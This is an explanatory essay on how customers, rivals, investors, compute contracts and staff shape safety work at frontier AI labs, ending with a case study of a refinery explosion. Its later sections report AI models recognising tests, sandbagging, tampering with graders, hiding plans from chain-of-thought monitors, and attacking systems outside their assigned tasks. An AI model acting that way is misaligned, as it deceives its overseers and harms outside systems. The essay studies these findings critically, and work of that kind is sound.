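# How market pressure shapes safety work at frontier AI labs

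## Frontier labs, their markets and their safety work

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text and software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX). They spend enormous sums competing for customers and capital, and several also say their technology could cause catastrophes. They do safety work to reduce that risk and for more ordinary reasons, such as keeping abusive content out of a chatbot. How much of each kind they do depends partly on market pressure, meaning the influence of customers, rivals, investors, creditors and competition for staff on a lab's decisions.

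Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the fullest accounts of any frontier lab. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus required of a US company before it sells shares to the public, with the Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, and its shares began trading on November 19. OpenAI has filed only confidentially and has put off its listing, while Google, Meta and SpaceX run AI alongside other large businesses. Anthropic is the natural example because it has disclosed so much, but that is no reason to think it feels market pressure more than the others do.

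### What a lab sells and how a model reaches customers

Labs sell access to models. Individuals mostly subscribe to a chat service, and businesses mostly pay by use. Anthropic calls this "pay-for-intelligence" and expects usage fees to bring in most of its revenue for the foreseeable future, according to *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (Financial Express, 2026). Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, citing the amended prospectus of November 2.

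A model first goes through pre-training, where it learns to predict text and other data on thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. In post-training, engineers train it further on example answers, ratings of its own answers and tasks with checkable results. This turns the text predictor into an assistant and determines much of how it responds to dangerous requests. Teams inside the lab, sometimes with outside testers, then measure what the model can do and how it misbehaves. By then, staff may already be using it in their own research and engineering. This is called internal deployment, and it can happen before a public release or without one. If executives approve a release, the lab usually publishes a system card (a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards), adds filters and account checks, and monitors how people use the model.

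Internal deployment is a large part of the business. Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic tells investors a model that helps build its successors could pass on flaws that would be hard to detect. So a lab that holds back a release while its own engineers keep using the model protects its customers but doesn't reduce the risk of passing flaws to later models.

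Most of the computing power goes into the next model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at most 27% of Anthropic's $8.95 billion first-half compute bill went to serving customers, and at least $5.93 billion to training, research and internal use. Labs spend this way because a lead does not last. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the best closed ones by only about four months on average. No paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old.

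That last figure doesn't necessarily reflect competition. Customers tend to move to a lab's newest version when it appears, so a lab that releases often will show a high share from recent models whatever its rivals do. A two-month delay for extra testing also wouldn't cost two months of revenue, since customers could keep paying for the previous model. The delay gets expensive when a rival releases something better during those two months, because the new model then has little or no lead when it comes out.

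### The kinds of safety work

Labs differ in how they organise safety work, but most of it falls under six headings:

- Product safeguards are the trained refusals, filters and account rules that keep a released model from producing abusive content, helping fraudsters or giving harmful advice.
- Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks on its own.
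- Alignment research tries to make models do what their developers and users intend, and to find out when they don't.
- Monitoring means checking the use of a model, by customers and inside the lab, for misuse and for actions that nobody asked for.
- Security keeps thieves away from the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and keeps models under test inside their test environments.
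- Governance covers the rules and bodies that decide who may approve or stop a release, including the lab's safety framework, a published policy that ties dangerous capability levels to required safeguards.

Safety work can also be divided by the kind of harm it addresses. Product safety work reduces harms to or by users of a released product, such as abusive content, bad advice or fraud. Catastrophic safety work is meant to prevent rare failures that cause mass or irreversible harm, such as AI-assisted biological attacks or loss of control over AI systems. The two differ in who gets hurt when the work fails, but they can share tools. For example, a lab may use similar software to filter out hate speech and questions about enhancing pathogens.

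An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and so is not reflected in the price. If a chatbot gives a paying customer bad legal advice, the customer bears the harm and can switch to another provider. If somebody used a model to start an epidemic, nearly all the victims would be people who had never bought anything from the lab. Courts could make the company pay for some of that harm, but even this liability is hard to price. According to CBS News, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

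### Customers

Business customers can reward a lab for models that behave predictably. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that safety and sales go together because enterprises want models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). The company courts businesses on that basis, according to the Associated Press report *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, published by Boston 25 News. The argument is plausible, although it also promotes Anthropic's products. A bank has good reason to pay for a model that will not leak its files, but much less reason to pay extra for tests of whether the model could help a stranger build a weapon.

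Customers that pay by use can also punish a lab quickly, because they can cut their spending without cancelling anything. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none supplied more than 10%. At Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different models, open models handled over half of the text in August, up from 13% in April, TechCentral.ie reports. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there, so buyers seem to send simpler work to cheaper models and keep paying Anthropic for the hard work.

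Enforcing rules against customers also reduces sales. Mint reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. On nine-month revenue of about $33 billion, that would be $1.7 to $2.3 billion. Some of these customers are probably other AI labs that train their own models on Claude's answers, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to shut those out. For the rest, safety enforcement conflicts with Anthropic's interest in revenue.

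### Rivals

Competition affects both the prices AI labs can charge and how fast they grow. TechCentral.ie cites a Morningstar estimate that the cost of processing a given amount of text with AI, at a given level of performance, fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to about 45% in the third. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with those of OpenAI and others, though he notes claims that summer is a slow season. He expected growth to recover after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

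Anthropic says in its prospectus that its safety precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not adopt similar constraints". Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the sentence is weak evidence that such a slowdown has hurt Anthropic. It does show that management considers the trade-off real enough to disclose.

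OpenAI's "code red" in December 2025 is an example of a lab shifting resources in response to a rival's release. Google had launched its Gemini 3 model in mid-November to strong reviews. About two weeks later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that improving ChatGPT now came first. The Wall Street Journal reported that he put off work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse, and encouraged temporary transfers between teams. The episode is evidence of how quickly a lab can reassign people, but the delayed projects were commercial, so it is not evidence that safety teams lost staff.

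Whether the emphasis on ChatGPT later hurt longer-term work is disputed. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had shifted resources away from long-term research and that senior staff had left as a result. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this and said that foundational research still took the majority of the company's compute and investment. His answer was about research as a whole, so we can't tell from it whether the share going to safety had grown or shrunk.

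Competition also gives each lab a stake in how the others behave. Anthropic tells investors that a serious incident at any frontier lab could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation on all of them. A lab's own spending on safety therefore gives it only limited protection from the consequences of another lab's carelessness.

### Investors

Investors reward growth with capital. Anthropic sold shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial offering on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its valuation swings widely. Shareholders were suggesting $2 trillion in mid-August, the slower third quarter lowered expectations to about $1.5 trillion, and the first day's trading brought the valuation back to about $2 trillion. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, who control 50.1%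 of the votes on ordinary matters, or the trust that elects most of the board. They influence the company through the share price and through what Anthropic must offer to raise more money. Creditors have similar influence, as Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, thezvi notes.

Investors learn about safety largely from the risk factors, the part of a prospectus that lists what could hurt the value of a company's shares. Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 of 335 pages, while SpaceX's fill 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News. Mint counts 88 separate factors in Anthropic's prospectus. The first is that Anthropic's models have behaved in unintended or misaligned ways and may do so again, including by taking harmful actions that nobody directed. Others concern models that resist shutdown or resort to blackmail, progress that is too fast for the company to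 evaluate, local opposition to data centres, and the loss of key staff.

The page count is easy to overinterpret, because companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic played down the danger in the same filing, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and presents alignment mostly as a prosaic engineering matter. This type of filing also treats every hazard as a hazard to the business, so the deaths of strangers would matter there through the lawsuits, regulation and lost customers that followed. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes takes the same view, treating rogue AI as an operational risk that grows as models gain autonomy and access to real systems. Investors who think this way have a reason to want fewer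 incidents, but only to the extent that those incidents cause losses for the company.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary with training and deployment. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said in a message reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This was the company's statement about itself, made on a day when keeping the promise required no sacrifice.

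### Compute contracts

Labs must book much of their computing capacity years in advance, before they know how much customers will use. By early November Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports another $150 to $175 billion in possible payments under deals without fixed amounts. Some published totals are lower because they rest on earlier drafts or treat conditional deals differently. Reuters, for example, found at least $518 billion of planned spending in a confidential draft, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). About 80% of that spending was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

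Of the $895.4 billion, $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months. Revenue at the third-quarter pace would total $67.8 billion over a year. Anthropic also held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale, so it could probably get through the next year even if growth stopped. The later years look harder. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, about one and a half times annual revenue at the third-quarter pace.

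This matters for safety because a lab's compute bill does not fall when the lab slows down. If Anthropic holds a model back for three months, it loses sales and still pays for the chips. However, the lab can choose how to use the chips under these contracts, so it could use idle capacity for safety experiments. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split. Booking too little compute is also expensive. Short-term compute costs far more than capacity under multi-year contracts, and the $5.0 billion Anthropic spent on it was the main reason for the company's $567 million operating loss in the third quarter.

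Some of the money goes to rivals. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). SpaceX is also one of Anthropic's large customers, and Google is a shareholder, supplier, reseller and competitor. A dispute with one of these companies over the pace of releases could therefore affect Anthropic in several ways at once.

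### Staff

Few people know how to train or test a frontier model, and they can take that knowledge to a competitor. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and $6.6 million in revenue per employee over the previous year, so losing even a small team can hurt the company. This gives researchers leverage over a lab. Those who joined to work on safety can leave or object publicly if they think the lab is cutting corners, and those who want to work on the strongest models may leave if it falls behind.

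Share ownership complicates the first threat. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, while most existing holders must keep the bulk of their shares for up to 180 days. If an engineer objects to a release during those months, much of her savings may depend on that release.

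## Safety that looks adequate to outsiders

Customers, investors and most regulators judge a lab's safety from outside, by trying the model, reading the system card and hearing about incidents that reach the press. A lab's safety looks adequate when they find it acceptable on this evidence, whether or not the underlying risk is low. A careless lab can produce much of the same evidence as a safe one.

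A lab's safety work can look adequate to outsiders when it isn't, even if nobody lies. Safetywashing means presenting general capability gains or minor measures as progress on safety, and a lab can do it with accurate figures, sometimes without meaning to mislead anyone. Companies can also set up committees and boards mainly for appearance. But much of what outsiders see is real safety work that covers only some of the risks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's flagship model resisted 99.79% of attacks in a test of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page to hijack the model, up from 96.23% for the previous model. This resistance protects customers from a real threat, but outsiders can learn almost nothing from it about whether Astra could help someone make a pathogen.

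### What buyers can check

In "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Suppose half the used cars in a town are worth $10,000 and half $4,000, and only the owners can tell which is which. A buyer choosing blindly will offer at most the average, $7,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and buyers who realise this offer only $4,000. The good cars go unsold, even though buyers would have paid more if they could identify them.

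A lab that spends heavily on safety its customers can't see is in a similar position to someone selling a good used car. It has higher costs than a rival that skips the work, but it can't charge more unless buyers believe the work was done. Akerlof noted that guarantees, brand names and licensing can help. Guarantees and brand names should work reasonably well for failures like leaking files or inventing facts. They work badly for catastrophes, since insurers may be unable to cover one and any lab can have a reputation for avoiding events that have never happened.

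Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973) coined the term "credence qualities" for features that a buyer can't cheaply judge even after the purchase. In one of their examples, a patient whose appendix has been removed feels the same whether or not it was diseased. A business can time a model's answers before signing up, and it will learn within weeks how often the model gets facts wrong. But the model's resistance to a determined bioterrorist is a credence quality, because a year without an AI-assisted epidemic looks the same to customers whether the safeguards worked or nobody tried to get past them.

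In both theories, the seller knows more than the buyer. Labs do know more than their customers, but they are often unsure too, because nobody can reliably measure how a model will behave in situations its developers never tried. A lab could therefore disclose everything it knew and still leave buyers uncertain.

### Rewards for visible work

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) studied what happens when an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. If a school ties teachers' pay to test scores, for example, teachers have a reason to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests miss. When tasks compete for the same time and attention, stronger rewards for the measured task draw effort away from the unmeasured one, and the employer can sometimes do better by paying a fixed wage. With an AI lab, customers and investors take the employer's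 place. They can't switch to a fixed wage, because each decides separately whom to buy from or fund.

The following example is an illustration and doesn't describe any actual lab. A lab has 100 units of staff and computing time for safety. It puts v units into visible work, such as refusals and published benchmarks, and h units into unseen work, such as searching for dangerous behaviour that no outsider has asked about. It chooses the split that maximises

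a√v + m√h

where a is the reward for visible work and m is the reward for unseen work, including the staff's own wish to do it. The square roots mean that each extra unit adds less than the one before. At the best split the lab gains nothing by moving a unit either way, so a/(2√v) = m/(2√h), which gives v/h = (a/m)².

| Rewards | Safety budget | Visible work | Unseen work |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = m | 100 | 50 | 50 |
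| a = 2m | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| a = 2m | 250 | 200 | 50 |
| a = 3m | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| a = 3m | 500 | 450 | 50 |

Because the ratio of rewards is squared, a market that rewards visible work twice as well as unseen work gets four times as much of it. Commercial success can make up for this. If the lab attracts customers and its safety budget grows to 250 units, the 20% it puts into unseen work comes to 50 units, the same amount as under equal rewards. Growth on this scale is realistic, given how fast Anthropic's revenue has risen, although its safety budget may not have grown at the same rate.

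This reply assumes that 50 units of unseen work remain enough. A stronger model may need far more, and rivals' budgets grow too, a dynamic that economists' models of races address. The example also treats the two kinds of work as fully separate. In practice they can share tools, so rewards for visible work also support some of the unseen work. The multitask problem should therefore worry us more when the two overlap less.

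### Benchmarks that mostly measure capability

Published measurements can mislead too, because a score labelled as safety may mostly reflect how capable the model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked this on 26 chat models, all now well behind the frontier.

To get a single number for capability, they first collected the models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning, and rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. That combination captured about 71% of the variation, so they used each model's position along it as its capabilities score. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, for example, and the older and smaller Llama-2 7B scored −1.86. Finally, they ranked the models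 by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order and −100% the reverse order.

Ren and colleagues found that capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and they treated any correlation below 40% as low. A higher safety benchmark score in their results always means safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse on safety.

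| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer, used as a measure of alignment | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions, also used in supervision research | 77.7% |
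| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike across age, gender and race | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoiding biased guesses when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer that the user prefers | −66.8% |

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of subject. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, while another measure, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. A lab could therefore report better calibration using the Brier score when its model had only learned more facts. Ren and colleagues also criticise Google DeepMind for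 citing a version of the BBQ bias test as a safety metric. That version has a 76.8% correlation with capability, and its creators included it only as a comparison for the ambiguous questions.

An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. A model that repeats fewer medical myths harms fewer people, whatever the reason. But a high correlation weakens a lab's claim to have made a special effort on safety, since training a bigger model would probably have produced much of the gain anyway. The figures may overstate the problem for today's frontier labs, because the study included models with as few as half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and correlations tend to be higher across such a wide range of models than among similar ones.

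Ren and colleagues noticed that scores on tests of moral knowledge correlated with capability while scores on tests of moral behaviour didn't, though they warned against relying on that distinction without measuring it. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish many tests of behaviour, but later research has found that capability can distort those tests in a different way.

### Models that recognise tests

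Capable models often notice that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2025), a group that tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 mentioned being evaluated in up to 33% of runs of one test. Later that year, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of its alignment tests and appeared to behave better as a result, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic still considered the model safe but saw an urgent need to make its tests more realistic.

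Anthropic has since begun to look for awareness of being tested that a model doesn't put into words. An investigator examines the model's internal states with interpretability tools, and a judge then scores each transcript. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts scored high enough to indicate that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and complains that Anthropic barely estimates in which direction, or by how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. I think the complaint is right, because 43% could mean that the audit badly overstates the model's good behaviour or that the model became slightly more polite.

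A model that recognizes when it is being tested can look safer than it is. If it behaves well only under observation, it will pass an alignment test. It can also sandbag, or deliberately do badly, on a test of dangerous capabilities. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's view that a misaligned model might do this to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. A model can also look less safe than it is, if it acts recklessly in a test because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

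IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all depend on model evaluations. If a model recognises that it is being tested, its published scores may mislead outsiders, and the lab's own executives may also be making decisions based on safety that only looks adequate.

Anthropic has been open about the problem. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In a draft of its prospectus, Anthropic called awareness of tests "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’*. In the public filing, it adds that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and that models, including its own, have tried to interfere with the systems that evaluate or grade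 them, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports. A company has legal reasons to disclose this to investors. Still, the situation differs from Akerlof's used-car market because the seller is telling buyers that it can't fully inspect its own product.

### Legible and illegible problems

The limits of outside judgement matter more or less depending on who decides whether to release a model and what they understand. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, which makes them unlikely to allow a release until it is solved. They may well allow a release despite an illegible problem, which is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Dai treats legibility as a spectrum but uses two categories for simplicity.

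He concludes that if leaders delay release only until the problems they can see are solved, then solving one of those problems brings the release of very powerful AI closer. This leaves researchers less time to work on the illegible problems, which are still unsolved. Work on highly legible problems could therefore do little to reduce existential risk, or even do harm. Customers are unlikely to ask about two of the neglected problems he lists in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*: people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and whether AI systems will be competent enough at philosophy to help with safety research.

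A problem can be legible to a lab's leaders even if customers have never heard of it, and publishing a finding doesn't make it legible if few readers know how to interpret it. Dai's argument is weakest in assuming that leaders will delay a release until the problems they understand are solved. If competition leads them to release models despite those problems, solving one makes the release safer and may not make it happen sooner.

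### The case of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and called it its most aligned model. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will attack systems outside its assignment. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI built the test after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July during a cybersecurity evaluation.

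In another test, the models worked in simulated email, sales and browsing software, with ambiguous instructions meant to cause mistakes. OpenAI counted misaligned outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. Without OpenAI's default instructions, which tell a model when to ask the user for approval, the rate of these outcomes fell from 18.8% for Sol to 3.4% for Astra. With the default instructions, it fell from 8.0% to 3.0%. This smaller improvement is still useful, and it is closer to what customers would experience.

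Meanwhile, Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor. Before answering, models like Astra write out a chain of thought, which a second model can check for signs of deception or sabotage. Astra's chains are often shorter and contain less evidence of misbehaviour. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes there. OpenAI told models to write their reasoning in odd ways, such as alternating capital and small letters. In chains of roughly 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. A model with that much control might be able to keep a harmful plan out of its written reasoning.

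OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to carry out sabotage and hide it. A more sensitive monitor that also had access to the model's actions caught nearly every attempt. Sandbagging, or deliberate failure, is harder to catch because it can look identical to honest failure. According to Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, has said he is very worried that Astra is already sandbagging on safety tasks it doesn't like.

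The best evidence that Astra became safer, rather than only looking safer, is a simulation in which OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested more often than Sol's (9.6% of tasks against 2.8%), but Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags after OpenAI removed every task where either model showed such awareness. However, this check catches only awareness that a model writes down, and Astra writes down less of its reasoning.

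Outside testers were more cautious. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges with internet access that seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked open-source software outside the scope of its task, which it never did in OpenAI's test. An explicit ban on internet access cut this to 2 runs in 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, so the institute couldn't tell whether it would do the same in a real setting. Apollo Research had three days with the model and saw it mention being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest effort setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

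The overall pattern roughly fits Holmström and Milgrom's result. Astra made fewer unauthorised purchases and leaked less data, which matters to paying customers, but its reasoning became harder to read, which matters mainly for catching a model that works against its developers. This doesn't show that OpenAI moved effort from the second problem to the first. Its researchers are still looking for the cause, and they are quite confident that changes to the architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* questions OpenAI's related claim that the loss of monitorability has little to do with recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model do more computation without writing anything down. If that claim is wrong, OpenAI gave up some protection against catastrophic risks for performance, which would be a much more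 direct effect of competition.

OpenAI itself published the unfavourable finding that monitorability had dropped, which is evidence against the idea that its safety reporting is mere show. The finding is the fifth of seven points in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released on launch day. Few outsiders could have discovered it, since even Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought for comparison. Six days later OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. It also extended its monitoring to customers' use of Astra whenever the model works with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* puts the extra computing cost of the new monitoring at 20%, a large expense for something meant only for show.

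The release is also evidence against Dai's assumption. OpenAI's leaders understood the monitoring problem well enough to describe it in a public summary, and they released the model anyway. The company's reason was that Astra did better than Sol on its alignment tests. Those tests are hard to rely on here, because a model that recognises tests and reveals less of its reasoning could pass them without being better aligned.

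## Safety meant to prevent catastrophic failures

Product safety work mostly deals with failures a lab can expect every week, while catastrophic safety work tries to prevent failures that may never have happened. The two kinds of work typically differ in five ways.

| | Product safety | Catastrophic safety |
|---|---|---|
| How often failures occur | Often, across millions of users | Rarely, and perhaps never so far |
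| Who sees them | Usually the user, soon afterwards | Possibly nobody until the damage has spread |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly users and the people they deal with | Mostly people with no connection to the lab |
| Whether anyone can undo the harm | Usually, with a correction, refund or update | Often not |
| Whether a failure needs a customer | Yes | No, a model under test or in internal use is enough |

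If a shop's chatbot invents a refund policy, a customer complains, the shop apologises, and engineers can check whether a change to the chatbot prevents the error. If a model gives someone the missing step in making a pathogen, the conversation could look to the lab like any other in which the user got a helpful answer. The lab might learn of the failure only from the resulting epidemic, when updating the model would not cure anyone and the company could compensate victims only up to the value of its assets.

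Some failures are hard to classify. Fraud harms outsiders, but it happens often and leads to many complaints. A death after bad medical advice is irreversible, but it is still a product failure because the harm comes through ordinary use and reaches one person at a time. For market pressure, the most important difference may be whether a failure can happen without a customer. A business can cancel its contract after a bad answer, but customers can't respond this way when the failure involves a model the lab has never sold.

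### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a dangerous failure has probability p each time a model runs, and that the runs are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't change the odds in another. The chance of getting through n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean runs, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

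Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is p ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a clean record of this length would occur less than 5% of the time.

Showing that a failure occurs in at most 1 in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs will miss the failure about 90% of the time. Product faults are much easier to study. A fault in 1 of 1,000 conversations appears about 1,000 times in a million, so engineers with a million conversations to examine can soon tell whether a fix has halved the fault's rate.

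Even a bound of 1 failure in 10,000 tasks allows up to 100 failures a day if a model carries out a million tasks a day. A lab trying to show that a disaster happens less than once in a billion tasks would need about 3 billion test runs without one, all realistic enough to count as evidence.

Counting in years gives an even weaker result. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so chatbots have been in mass use for about four years. The 3/n shortcut fails when n is that small, but the full equation gives an upper bound of about 53% per year. Four years without a catastrophe would therefore, taken alone, be compatible with a one-in-two risk each year.

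A clean record can still be strong evidence against a high failure rate. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure, while one that fails once in a million has a 99.7% chance. But 3,000 clean runs barely help to distinguish a failure rate of one in 100,000 from one in a million, and those are the differences that matter for catastrophes.

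All of this assumes that test runs are independent and resemble real use, which is doubtful. If a lab tests 100 situations in 300 wordings each, it gets 30,000 runs but may learn little more than it would from 100. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be nearer 3% than 0.01%. Attackers also search for a wording that works rather than picking requests at random, and they may share it, so failures can come in clusters. Models that recognise tests may behave differently in real use, as the previous section described. When the lab releases a new model, much of the old model's test record no longer applies.

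### Injury rates and explosions at BP

Oil companies have faced a similar measurement problem for decades. They distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers slips, falls, vehicle accidents and other events that usually hurt one worker. Process safety covers leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once, including neighbours of the plant.

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured about 180 other people (*Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*). The Board, which investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to set up an independent panel. BP set up and paid for one, chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually known as the Baker Panel, examined all five of BP's US refineries and, with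 its staff, interviewed more than 700 people. Under its charter, the panel was not to duplicate the investigation into the causes of the explosion, so its report is evidence about how BP managed safety but doesn't establish that misleading statistics caused the accident.

Before the explosion, BP mainly used injury rates to measure process safety. The company had worked hard on personal safety and improved it significantly. The Baker Panel found that BP mistook falling injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable too. But injury rates didn't predict process safety performance at the five refineries.

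BP also had some better data, including several measures relevant to process safety, but it apparently didn't understand or accept what they implied about the risk of a major accident. Staff combined the figures as reports moved up the company, so the reports that reached the refining and marketing division no longer showed each refinery separately.

Bonuses had a similar weakness. Safety typically determined about 30% of refinery workers' variable pay, so BP did not reward output alone. But the panel found that between 2000 and 2005 management apparently left specific process safety measures out of the performance contracts it passed down the company. This resembles Holmström and Milgrom's multitask problem, except that both tasks were kinds of safety work, and BP rewarded the kind it knew how to measure.

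After the explosion, BP started to monitor several process safety measures at the corporate level and worked with outside experts to review them. The panel warned that time without an accident is "not necessarily an indication that all is well", and it recommended using two kinds of measures. Lagging indicators count failures that have already happened, such as unexpected leaks. Leading indicators measure conditions that make a failure more likely, such as the share of equipment that is overdue for inspection. Leading indicators can't guarantee safety, since equipment can fail even when every inspection is up to date, but they give managers something to act on before an accident.

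The role of money is less clear. The panel didn't have enough information to determine whether BP had ever held back safety spending to save money. But Merritt notes that her agency's preliminary findings of October 2006 pointed to corporate cost cutting, and that BP executives had known about safety problems at Texas City before the explosion.

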